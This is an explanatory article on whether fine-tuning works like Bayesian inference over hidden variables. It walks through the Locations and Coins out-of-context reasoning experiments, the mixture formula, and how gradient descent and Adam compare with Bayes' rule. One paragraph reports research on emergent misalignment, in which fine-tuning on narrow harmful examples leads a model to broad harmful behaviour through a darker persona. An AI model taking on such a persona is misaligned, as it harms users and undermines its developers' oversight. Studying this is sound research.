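# Fine-tuning as implicit Bayesian inference over latent variables

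## Background: learning a hidden fact from scattered examples

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, specific dataset. After fine-tuning on thousands of small examples, a model can sometimes answer questions that depend on a fact none of the examples states. Implicit Bayesian inference is a proposed explanation of this effect. It treats the hidden fact as a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the examples but appears in none of them. On this explanation, fine-tuning changes the probabilities the model gives to possible answers about the variable, much as Bayes' rule updates a probability given new evidence.

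### Pretraining, fine-tuning and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers set the weights by running the network over an enormous body of text and measuring how badly it predicts each token. The measure is the loss:

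loss = −log P(next token | text so far)

The loss is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 (using natural logarithms) if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

Fine-tuning keeps the same loss and procedure but changes the data. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Because these matrices are low-rank, each can alter a layer's output along only a few directions. A network's activations are the numbers each layer computes as it processes an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

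### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of inductive out-of-context reasoning. The latent state z is one value from a set Z of possible values. A process φ_T that depends on z produces the training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, and a different process φ_E, which also depends on z, produces the test questions. The researchers fine-tune the model on the documents, then ask it the questions with none of the documents in the prompt. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and a model must need to have learned z in training to do well on them. A model that does well shows inductive out-of-context reasoning. The reasoning is "out-of-context" because the evidence is absent from the context window, the text available to the model when it answers, and "inductive" because the answer depends on combining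 many documents.

The broader term, out-of-context reasoning, covers any conclusion reached through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, illustrates it with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, which a model has to answer immediately. The model must combine two stored facts in one step. Inductive out-of-context reasoning can require hundreds of observations, each nearly uninformative on its own.

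### The Locations experiment

Locations is one of five tasks in the 2024 paper. In the others, the hidden fact is something like the bias of a coin or the definition of an arithmetic function. Treutlein and colleagues chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos and gave each a code name made of the word "City" and a random five-digit number, so Paris might become City 50337. Each training example is a question and its answer about either the distance or the compass direction between a coded city and another city. One example puts Santiago 11,800 kilometres from City 50337; another places City 50337 north of Kinshasa. About half the data consists of direction questions, though the paper's abstract mentions only distances.

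The researchers tried to block shortcuts to the answer. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the coded city, because a list of close neighbours would reveal its location. They added a random error of up to 200 km, up or down, to each distance so that the figures would not match numbers memorised in pretraining, then rounded the result to the nearest hundred. They compared each coded city with 500 known cities spread across countries. Two kinds of question, each phrased five ways, produced 5,000 examples per coded city. Comparisons among the coded cities added 45 more per city, bringing the total for all five to 25,225. Training went through the set once.

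The model did get one large hint, because every training example and test question begins with an instruction describing an assistant with access to the names of real cities that a GPS company encodes as ID numbers. Since the model was given that City 50337 stands for a real city, it only had to work out which one.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each with its own code names, comparison cities and phrasings. The models' error averaged 283 km on distances to far cities that were left out of training. It was larger for cities nearer than 2,000 km, where the correct distances were smaller than any the models had trained on for known cities. When the researchers asked for the real name of a coded city, the models gave the correct one 56% of the time on average, based on 100 sampled replies per question and excluding refusals. Guessing evenly among the five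 hidden cities would score 20%. Because a model might produce "Paris" often regardless of the question, the researchers also measured how often each name came up across all the code names, and the fine-tuned models beat that baseline.

A second set of questions asked for a common food in the city behind the code name. The model had to pick one letter out of five, and the wrong dishes came from nearby countries. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington. Answering takes two steps, from code name to country and from country to dish, and the model could not write out the first. The models put 57% of their probability on the right dish. This figure is not comparable with the slightly lower one for naming the city, because choosing among five printed options is easier than producing a name. The food result does show that the models could connect the code name to knowledge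 that has nothing to do with geometry.

Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk that predates the experiment, described two points at which the inference could happen. The model could retrieve the separate facts and combine them when it answers, or training could already have combined them into a single fact that the model looks up. Treutlein and colleagues have some evidence for the second route. They put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning, and it did no better than baseline. If the model cannot name the city with 200 measurements in its prompt, the fine-tuned model probably does not name it by recalling measurements from memory just before it answers. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because the researchers did not try to optimise the prompts and did not let the model reason step by step.

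The choice of famous cities also matters. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave Istanbul instead, even when the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to a strong pretraining bias towards well-known places, and they chose their five famous cities to avoid the problem. The 56% figure therefore comes from places that the model was already biased towards.

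All this dates from 2024, on models that OpenAI has since replaced. Five runs on GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the hidden-city questions and reduced the distance error to about 180 km. Direct repeats on newer models appear scarce. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ran Locations on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weights model from Google, and found that the result depended on where they put the LoRA matrices. The model showed almost no sign of having worked out the city when all layers had matrices, but it showed some for Tokyo when only layer 14, 15 or 16 had one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the single-layer version avoids overfitting, that is, fitting the training examples too closely to generalise. The same kind of evidence and the same pretrained model led to an inference in one case and almost none in the other, which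 is hard to explain by evidence and prior belief alone.

Evidence for the broader phenomenon goes beyond this one task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews later findings, including one in which researchers trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century and it then behaved in general as if it were from that century.

### Bayes' rule and log-odds

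Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. For a latent variable z and an observed example d,

P(z | d) = P(d | z) × P(z) / P(d)

P(z) is the prior, the probability of each value of z before observing the example d. P(d | z) is the likelihood, the probability of d if z has that value. P(z | d) is the posterior, the probability of each value after observing d. The denominator P(d) only makes the posteriors add up to 1, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

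Suppose a coded city is either Paris or London, with prior probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and one training example puts it 5,800 km from New York. The real distances are about 5,840 km from Paris and 5,570 km from London. With the error and rounding used in the Locations data, the example gives 5,800 km whenever the distance plus the error falls between 5,750 and 5,850 km. If the city is Paris, the noisy distance lies between 5,640 and 6,040 km, and a quarter of that range rounds to 5,800, so the likelihood is 0.25. If the city is London, the noisy distance lies between 5,370 and 5,770 km, and only the top 20 km of that range rounds to 5,800, so the likelihood is 0.05.

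Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for Paris and 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 for London. These sum to 0.1, so one noisy distance raises the probability of Paris from a prior of 0.25 to a posterior of 0.0625 / 0.1 = 0.625.

The same sum is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. Taking the ratio cancels P(d), and taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

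log [P(Paris | d) / P(London | d)] = log [P(Paris) / P(London)] + log [P(d | Paris) / P(d | London)]

In the example the prior log-odds are log(1/3) = −1.10, the evidence adds log(5) = 1.61, and the result is 0.51. Zero would mean even odds. A second, independent example of equal strength would add another 1.61 and bring the total to 2.12, or a probability of 0.89 for Paris. How much a single example adds depends heavily on what it happens to be:

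| Distance to New York in the example | Likelihood if Paris | Likelihood if London | Added to the log-odds for Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 km | 0.025 | 0.25 | −2.30 |
| 5,700 km | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5,800 km | 0.25 | 0.05 | +1.61 |
| 5,900 km | 0.25 | 0 | unlimited: London is impossible |

An exact Bayesian reasoner with 500 such distances, to cities in every direction, would be almost certain of the answer. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, at 56%, fell far short of that. The average may combine near-certainty for some cities with failure for others, but either way the models match Bayes' rule only approximately at best.

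Training on correct answers also does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour in general. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports tests on a flight recommendation task, in which a model has to infer hidden variables from a few observations. Fine-tuning on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, while ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers produced less Bayesian behaviour. That experiment concerns how a model reasons after fine-tuning, whereas Locations raises the question of whether fine-tuning itself works like a Bayesian update.

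### The puzzle

The loss in Locations depends on how well the model predicts distances and directions, not on whether it can name the city. A network could meet the training objective by storing a pair of coordinates for each code name and calculating from those, without linking City 50337 to the word "Paris" or to French cooking. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain why fine-tuning so often produces the link.

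A fact learned through one task does not always become usable in others. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks from scratch on seven geometric tasks, including distances and angles, about the same 5,075 real cities. He then invented 100 new cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on examples that included them in only one task. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities in all the tasks to a significant degree. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park's networks were never trained on prose, and his new cities were new points on the map rather than aliases for old ones, so the networks could not draw on existing knowledge of a city like Paris. Still, half the Locations data consists of distances, the task that did not carry over to the others in Park's experiment.

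A correct answer also does not prove that the model reached it by sound inference. *Generalization or Hallucination?* concludes from experiments on five language models that the same tendency to associate concepts produces correct generalisations when the concepts are causally connected and false statements when they are not.

The puzzle has three main answers. On the Bayesian account, the model could already represent "this city is Paris" as one possible cause of such examples, and fine-tuning raises the probability of that cause because it predicts the distances better than the alternatives do. On the direction account, which Wang and colleagues favour, fine-tuning mostly adds one vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a concept it already has and everything connected to it. On the shortcut account, the model learns whatever surface feature or local association lowers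 the training loss, without inferring a common cause, and produces the name "Paris" only where those associations happen to lead to it.

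## The Bayesian account written as a model

In the Paris and London example, one distance raised the probability of Paris from 0.25 to 0.625. The Bayesian account extends that calculation to a whole fine-tuning set, and then to questions on other subjects. Let D be the training examples d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, let x be a test question and let y be a possible answer. On this account the fine-tuned model behaves like a mixture, a weighted average over the values of the latent variable z:

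p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) × p(z | D)

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × p(d₁ | z) × p(d₂ | z) × … × p(dₙ | z)

Σ_z means a sum over every value of z, and ∝ means "proportional to".

### The terms of the mixture

The prior p(z) comes from pretraining. In Locations, it is the probability of each real city being the one behind a new code name.

The likelihood p(d | z) is the probability the model would give to a training example d if it took z as given. *Connecting the Dots* computed the loss only on the answers, so the likelihood is the probability of the answer given the question and z, and the wording of the questions adds no evidence about z.

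The component p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y to test question x, given a value of z. A researcher can estimate it without fine-tuning by stating z in the prompt, for example by writing that City 50337 is Paris and then asking for a common food there. The pretrained model already has the knowledge it needs to answer.

The posterior p(z | D) is the only term that depends on the fine-tuning data, so the data can affect an answer only by changing the posterior. The table applies this to the Paris and London example, with component probabilities invented for illustration.

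| Answer about the coded city | Probability if Paris | Probability if London | Before the distance | After the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People there speak French | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Boeuf bourguignon is a common food | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| It is in Europe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The example was about kilometres, but it changed the answers about language and food. Each answer changes by the shift in the posterior, 0.375, times the difference between the two components. The answer about Europe does not change because it is the same for Paris and London.

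Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applies the same idea to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. In this account, z is the kind of author the model is imitating, and "the revision shows up everywhere because the latent is used everywhere". Nadaf contrasts this with an accumulation account, in which the harmful behaviour is broad because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to control unrelated behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats character as a variable that governs behaviour across tasks, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat training examples as evidence about the character of the AI assistant.

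The formula multiplies the likelihoods as if the examples were independent once z is fixed, so a reworded copy of a measurement would wrongly count as a new one. It also leaves out any information the test question might contain about z.

A more serious assumption is that fine-tuning does not change the components. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) questions this. It proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data may shift the assistant towards a darker persona and also make the model's whole repertoire of personas poorer and less distinct. The first change is to p(z | D) and the second is to p(y | x, z). A prompt that names a persona can distinguish these changes, because it more or less fixes z. If only p(z | D) has changed, the model should play the named persona as well as it did before fine-tuning.

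### Where the formula comes from

The mixture formula predates the work on fine-tuning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) used it to explain how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", even though nobody trained it to learn from such lists and ordinary documents rarely look like them.

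Xie and colleagues start from the long-range coherence of pretraining documents. A biography remains a biography throughout, so a model that predicts its later sentences well has to infer the type of document from the earlier ones. In their mathematical model, each document has a latent concept θ, drawn from a prior p(θ), and a hidden Markov model generates the tokens. It moves randomly between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a token at each step. The concept θ sets these transition probabilities and stays the same for the whole document. Pretraining text as a whole is then a mixture of hidden Markov models, one per concept.

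A prompt in this setting consists of n examples that share one concept θ*, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, with a test input at the end. The proof assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, that θ* is one of the pretraining concepts, and that the prior gives every concept some probability. Further conditions keep the delimiter from favouring one concept much more than another. When the fit is exact, the model's answer to the test input is an average over concepts weighted by p(θ | prompt). This is the mixture formula with the prompt in place of D.

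Inference from a prompt is hard to analyse because a prompt is a very improbable document. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation, not by "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump adds noise to the inference. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true concept θ* includes the factor exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the rival and θ*. If r converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues show that this happens when the information in each example exceeds the error terms from the jumps. They measure that information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ*, summed over the example's tokens.

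If every rival meets that condition, the model's most likely answer becomes the most likely answer under θ* as n grows, and no predictor can do better. When some rivals are too similar to θ* to meet it, Xie and colleagues prove only that, under extra assumptions, the bound on the remaining error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

They also trained small networks on synthetic text with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Learning from the prompt failed when the pretraining text had only one concept and when the prompt's concept was absent from pretraining, and both failures fit the theory.

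Other results don't follow from it. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 96% accuracy while a 12-layer transformer reached 81%, although the two had almost the same loss on pretraining text. So networks that fit the pretraining distribution about equally well can still respond to prompts quite differently. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* argues more generally that pretraining only weakly constrains what a model does with prompts unlike its training text.

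### Why the proof does not cover fine-tuning

The whole proof concerns one fixed distribution p. It conditions p on text that includes the examples, so Bayes' rule holds automatically, as it does for any distribution. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the process as "locating" a concept the model already has, without changing any parameters.

Fine-tuning replaces p with a new distribution. At test time the training examples are no longer in the context, so the model cannot condition on them, and probability theory alone does not determine how the new distribution relates to p. That relation depends on how gradient descent changes the weights.

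Even if the model fits p exactly, that doesn't determine what fine-tuning will do. Many different settings of the weights can compute the same p, and a gradient step can lead from them to different distributions. The Gemma runs by Wang and colleagues come close to demonstrating this, because the result depended on where the LoRA matrices were placed. The theorem behind the mixture formula therefore doesn't cover fine-tuning, and applying the formula there is a new conjecture.

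### Three strengths of the claim

"Fine-tuning is Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version is that the fine-tuned model behaves as if it had updated a belief about z. To support this, a researcher needs a single posterior that fits the answers to many kinds of question. They could estimate p(z | D) from the answers about food, use it to predict the answers about language, and check that both sets of answers change as expected when the number of training examples changes.

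Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran such a test on prompts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a narcissist, and modelled the log-odds of the persona as a prior plus accumulated evidence. They also pushed the model towards or away from the persona with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to its activations. Their formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. The formula has free parameters, though, and one of them makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, whereas independent evidence would grow in proportion to it. The behaviour therefore resembles a Bayesian update in which later examples count for less.

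A stronger version holds that some measurable quantity inside the network acts as the belief. This quantity should rise as informative training examples accumulate, and it should predict answers in several domains. Those correlations would not be enough to establish the claim. Setting the quantity by hand in the original model should also produce the same spread of answers as fine-tuning, and holding it fixed during fine-tuning should prevent that spread. Bigelow and colleagues provide part of this evidence for prompts, but they did not test fine-tuning. In their model, a steering vector acts like a change to the prior, shifting the log-odds in proportion to its size, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

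This version of the claim is compatible with the direction account, because the size of the added vector could be the log-odds. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to check whether that size depends on the prior and the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

The strongest version is that training computes Bayes' rule, so that each example changes the log-odds by exactly its log-likelihood ratio. The two would have to match numerically with no fitted parameters, and the outcome should not depend on the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Rereading a record of the same coin flip provides no new evidence, but gradient descent takes another step each time it sees the same example. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites a separate mathematical result, that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate samples from an approximate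 posterior. That posterior is over the network's weights, so the result does not establish whether the model's belief about a particular z follows Bayes' rule.

### The Coins experiment

Coins, another of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, allows a numerical check because the likelihoods are easy to write down. Each model was trained on flips of four coins with names such as KLS. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The two biased coins had the same bias, which was 0.7 for half the models and 0.8 for the other half. Each training example was a few lines of Python, in one of 15 variants, whose output depended on a single flip. Each model trained for four epochs on 1,500 examples per coin. One of the test questions was whether a given coin was more likely to have landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips.

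A single flip says very little about that. Heads changes the log-odds for 0.7 over 0.8 by log(0.7/0.8) = −0.134, and tails changes them by log(0.3/0.2) = +0.405. If the true bias is 0.7, the average change per flip is

0.7 × (−0.134) + 0.3 × 0.405 ≈ 0.028 nats

A nat is the unit of log-odds when the logarithm is natural. The 5,800 km distance in the Paris and London example was worth 1.61 nats, nearly 60 times as much.

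Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to log(9) = 2.20 nats. Starting from even odds, the log-odds reach that level on average after about 80 flips. The standard deviation after 80 flips is also about 2.2 nats, so roughly one run in six would still favour the wrong bias.

A test that fixes the number of flips in advance therefore needs more. The natural rule is to choose 0.8 if more than about 75% of the flips are heads, which is close to the midpoint between the two biases. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that reducing the error to 10% takes at least 122 flips, and reducing it to 5% takes 200.

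The models had far more evidence than that. For the 0.7 coin, the 1,500 examples contained 1,050 heads and 450 tails, which gives 42 nats in favour of 0.7, or odds of more than 10¹⁸ to 1. An exact Bayesian reasoner would have answered correctly in both conditions unless it started with an extremely lopsided prior.

All the fine-tuned models preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. Accuracy was above the 50% baseline but low. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of that preference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. An exact test would need more than 122 coin flips to do as well as 22 out of 24. So the models had probably combined evidence from over a hundred examples, even though their stated answers didn't reflect most of that information.

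One reason for the shared preference may be that the models learned biases that were too strong. On the training questions, they gave a probability of about 0.97 to the likelier side of the 0.8 coins and about 0.82 to the likelier side of the 0.7 coins. Choosing "80" over "70" is consistent with predicting heads 82% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the answers against the learned biases, but the results were inconclusive. Multiple-choice scores did not change, and scores for writing out the probability in code rose for GPT-4 and fell for GPT-3.5.

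The overshoot is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, because 1,200 heads in 1,500 flips favor a bias of 0.8 over 0.97 by about 338 nats. It is also hard to reconcile with ordinary training, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency in the data. The researchers suggest that the overshoot may come from the models' earlier training on human feedback, which is known to make output probabilities more extreme, or from some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Either way, it is a problem for every account, not just the Bayesian one.

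GPT-3.5 also failed to tell biased coins from fair ones, though GPT-4 did very well. This task ought to be easier because each flip gives about 0.082 nats of evidence for separating a bias of 0.7 from 0.5, three times as much as for separating 0.7 from 0.8. A defender of the mixture formula could reply that GPT-3.5 had the right posterior but a poor component, so it would have answered badly even if the bias were certain. That may be true, but the same reply could be made about almost any failure, so it needs a separate check, such as stating the bias in the prompt and asking the original GPT-3.5 whether the coin is fair.

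As in Locations, prompting did worse than fine-tuning. With up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on Coins, although 200 flips are enough for an exact reasoner to tell the two biases apart 95% of the time. The theorem of Xie and colleagues does not cover fine-tuning, the setting in which the model succeeded.

### What the account predicts

The mixture formula makes five predictions about fine-tuning.

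1. The result depends on the prior, but enough evidence overcomes it. If a bias of 0.7 starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against 0.8, it needs an extra 6.9 nats to draw level, or about 245 flips. Only a prior of zero is permanent. The models that answered Istanbul for Ankara fit the first half of this prediction much better than the second.

2. Evidence accumulates. The log-odds should grow in proportion to the number of independent examples, so the probability of the right answer follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast around even odds and then flat. An example that is equally likely under every value of z should change nothing, however many times it appears.

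3. Order makes no difference, because a product of likelihoods is the same in any order. The small transformers of Xie and colleagues already broke this rule with examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning has a further reason to break it, since each gradient step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind.

4. Learning transfers to everything that depends on z and to nothing else. The answers should also move together during training, since they share one posterior. If a model could name the city behind a code name long before it could name the country, and had no trouble naming the country of a city given in the prompt, that would count against the account.

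5. A model cannot infer a value of z that it cannot represent. Such a value has no component p(y | x, z) and a prior of zero, so no amount of data can raise its posterior. The failure on unseen concepts in the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues is the equivalent for prompts.

The fifth prediction is the hardest to test in a large model, because nobody has a list of what the model can represent. In another of their tasks, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of simple functions, and it could then write out definitions such as x + 883, which probably appear rarely in pretraining text. This result can still be consistent with the Bayesian account. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests treating a concept as a combination of several latent variables, and a model that can represent addition and the number 883 may not need a separate concept for x + 883. But if researchers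 can call any combination representable after seeing the results, the prediction can never fail. They would have to establish before fine-tuning whether the model can represent z, for instance by stating z in a prompt and checking whether the pretrained model can use it.

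## How gradient descent could perform the update

The mixture formula gives the posterior a fine-tuned model should have, but gradient descent never multiplies a prior by a likelihood. Gradient descent and Bayesian updating can be compared exactly in a toy model whose only adjustable part is its probability distribution over z.

### The gradient of a mixture

Suppose the toy model has one adjustable number a_z, called a logit, for each value z of the latent variable. The softmax function turns the logits into mixture weights that add up to 1:

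π_z = exp(a_z) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

The model gives a training example d the probability p(d) = Σ_z π_z × p(d | z), and the components p(d | z) stay frozen. The weight π_z is the model's current belief in z. After one example, Bayes' rule would replace it with the posterior weight

r_z = π_z × p(d | z) / p(d)

Raising a_z raises π_z and lowers all the other weights. The derivative of π_k with respect to a_z is π_z × (1 − π_z) when k = z, and −π_k × π_z otherwise. Putting these into the derivative of log p(d) gives

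∂ log p(d) / ∂a_z = [π_z × p(d | z) − π_z × Σ_k π_k × p(d | k)] / p(d) = r_z − π_z

So the gradient is the posterior weight minus the current weight. The two learning rules, with η as the learning rate, are:

- gradient ascent on the log-likelihood: add η × (r_z − π_z) to a_z
- exact Bayes: add log p(d | z) to a_z

The same examples are informative under gradient descent and Bayes' rule. The gradient for z is positive exactly when z predicts the example better than the current mixture does. If every value of z predicts the example equally well, neither rule changes any belief.

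Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, derives a similar identity for any loss built from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which includes the usual loss for language models. He notes that this is an old result in statistics, known as Fisher's identity, and concludes that for such losses "learning and inference are the same process viewed at different levels". This conclusion goes further than the identity, because r_z is the posterior after a single example, given the current weights. Bayes' rule would make r_z the new belief, whereas gradient ascent only uses the gap between r_z and π_z to set how far the logit moves.

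### Unlikely hypotheses

The difference is largest for a hypothesis with a low prior. If one of two hypotheses has a prior of 0.001, its log-odds start at −6.91. If every example is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the other, Bayes' rule adds log(2) = 0.69 per example, so the odds are even after about 10 examples.

For gradient ascent, r = 2π/(1 + π), so the gradient is π(1 − π)/(1 + π), or about 0.001 at the start. At a learning rate of 1, the first example raises one logit by that amount and lowers the other equally, which adds about 0.002 to the log-odds instead of 0.69. Reaching even odds takes about 510 examples at this learning rate.

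| Prior of the correct hypothesis | Examples to even odds, exact Bayes | Examples to even odds, gradient ascent at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 7 | about 60 |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 510 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | about 5,000 |

Under Bayes' rule, a prior ten times lower costs three or four more examples. Under gradient ascent it eventually costs ten times as many. The reason is easier to see if the gradient is written as

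r_z − π_z = π_z × [p(d | z) / p(d) − 1]

The bracket measures how well z predicts the example, and the factor π_z makes the update small when the model gives z little probability. Learning is therefore slow at first and much faster later. With a prior of 0.001, the correct hypothesis has a probability of only about 1% after 450 examples, but reaches 50% after about 60 more. No fixed learning rate can correct this, because matching Bayes' rule would take a rate of about 350 at the start and about 2 when the probability is 50%.

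Gradient ascent also limits the effect of very strong evidence. In the Paris and London example, a distance of 5,900 km from New York rules London out. But one gradient step at rate 1 adds only 1.5 to the log-odds for Paris, so London still has a probability of 0.40.

These numbers are only illustrative, and 510 examples is not an estimate for GPT-3.5. A real network doesn't have a separate logit for every city, and a step that helps one hypothesis changes weights that many others also use. But if fine-tuning has even a weak version of the factor π_z, unlikely hypotheses will lose to likely ones much more often than they would under Bayes' rule. This is one possible reason why the models in *Connecting the Dots* kept answering Istanbul instead of Ankara. Experiments are needed to test whether the first gradient step on a real model has this form, and a later section covers them.

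### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

The factor π_z depends on using logits as the adjustable numbers. Natural gradient descent removes this dependence because it measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the model's probabilities. With two hypotheses, it divides the gradient with respect to the log-odds by π(1 − π). Each example in the illustration then adds 1/(1 + π) to the log-odds, and the unlikely hypothesis reaches even odds after 8 examples, slightly sooner than under Bayes' rule.

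*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* proves that, with a different loss, one natural-gradient step at a learning rate of 1 is exactly Bayes' rule in models where the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. That loss is the average of −log p(d | z) over the current beliefs about z. In the toy model, the step adds log p(d | z) to each logit. Language models are instead trained with the negative logarithm of the average probability.

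Developers rarely use natural gradients on large models because they take a lot of computation. Adam is a more common optimiser. For every weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A gradient that stays near 0.001 therefore produces about the same step as one that stays near 0.3. If Adam trained the toy model with a learning rate of α, each logit would move by roughly α per example, and the unlikely hypothesis would need about 6.9/(2α) examples, which is 345 for α = 0.01 and 10 for α = 0.35.

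Adam can make up for a low prior, but it discards most of the information about the strength of the evidence. If every example favoured a hypothesis by 1%, Adam would move towards it about as fast as if every example favoured it two to one. It also fully offsets a low prior only when the hypothesis has its own weights. In a network, larger gradients from other hypotheses pass through the same weights and dominate Adam's running average of squared gradients, so the unlikely hypothesis's small gradient stays small after Adam divides by the square root of that average.

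### What the mixture converges to

Even with unlimited data, gradient descent and Bayes' rule can converge to different weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the toy model has only two components, a bias of 0.5 and a bias of 0.9. With equal weights, the mixture predicts heads with probability 0.7. This minimises the average loss, so the average gradient is zero and the weights stay equal. Exact Bayesian updating instead shifts the log odds towards 0.5 by about 0.071 nats per flip on average, which amounts to odds of more than 1,000 to 1 after 100 flips.

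The difference arises because the loss scores each example separately, as if every flip came from its own randomly chosen coin, whereas Bayes' rule assumes that one coin produced all the flips. Gradient descent therefore fits the proportion of examples that each component seems to explain. The two procedures agree in the long run if the true value is among the components and no blend of the others gives the same predictions. In Coins, an equal blend of 0.6 and 0.8 predicts each flip exactly as a bias of 0.7 does. The training loss is the same whether the model puts all its probability on 0.7 or splits it equally between 0.6 and 0.8, so any preference has to come from the starting weights or the optimiser.

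### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Bayes' rule becomes easier to compare with training when it takes the form of a quantity to minimise. Let q(z) be any assignment of probabilities to the values of z, and define

F(q) = Σ_z q(z) × [−log p(D | z)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the expected loss on the training data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, Σ_z q(z) × log [q(z) / p(z)], which is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q moves away from it. Combining the logarithms, and using p(z) × p(D | z) = p(z | D) × p(D), gives

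F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(z | D)) − log p(D)

The last term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so F is lowest when q is exactly the posterior. For the Paris and London example, with a prior of 0.25 for Paris and a single distance of 5,800 km, the values are:

| Probability given to Paris | Expected loss | Divergence from the prior | F |
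|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the prior) | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| 0.625 (the posterior) | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Certainty about Paris gives the lowest expected loss, but after one example the penalty for moving that far from the prior outweighs the reduction in loss. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) starts from this objective and derives a wide range of standard training algorithms by choosing different approximations for q.

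Multiplying the divergence term by a number λ changes the minimum to

q(z) ∝ p(z) × p(D | z)^(1/λ)

This is a tempered posterior, which *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) defines as the prior times a power of the likelihood. A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power near 0 leaves the prior nearly unchanged. A power above 1 counts the same evidence more than once.

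### Epochs, learning rate and early stopping

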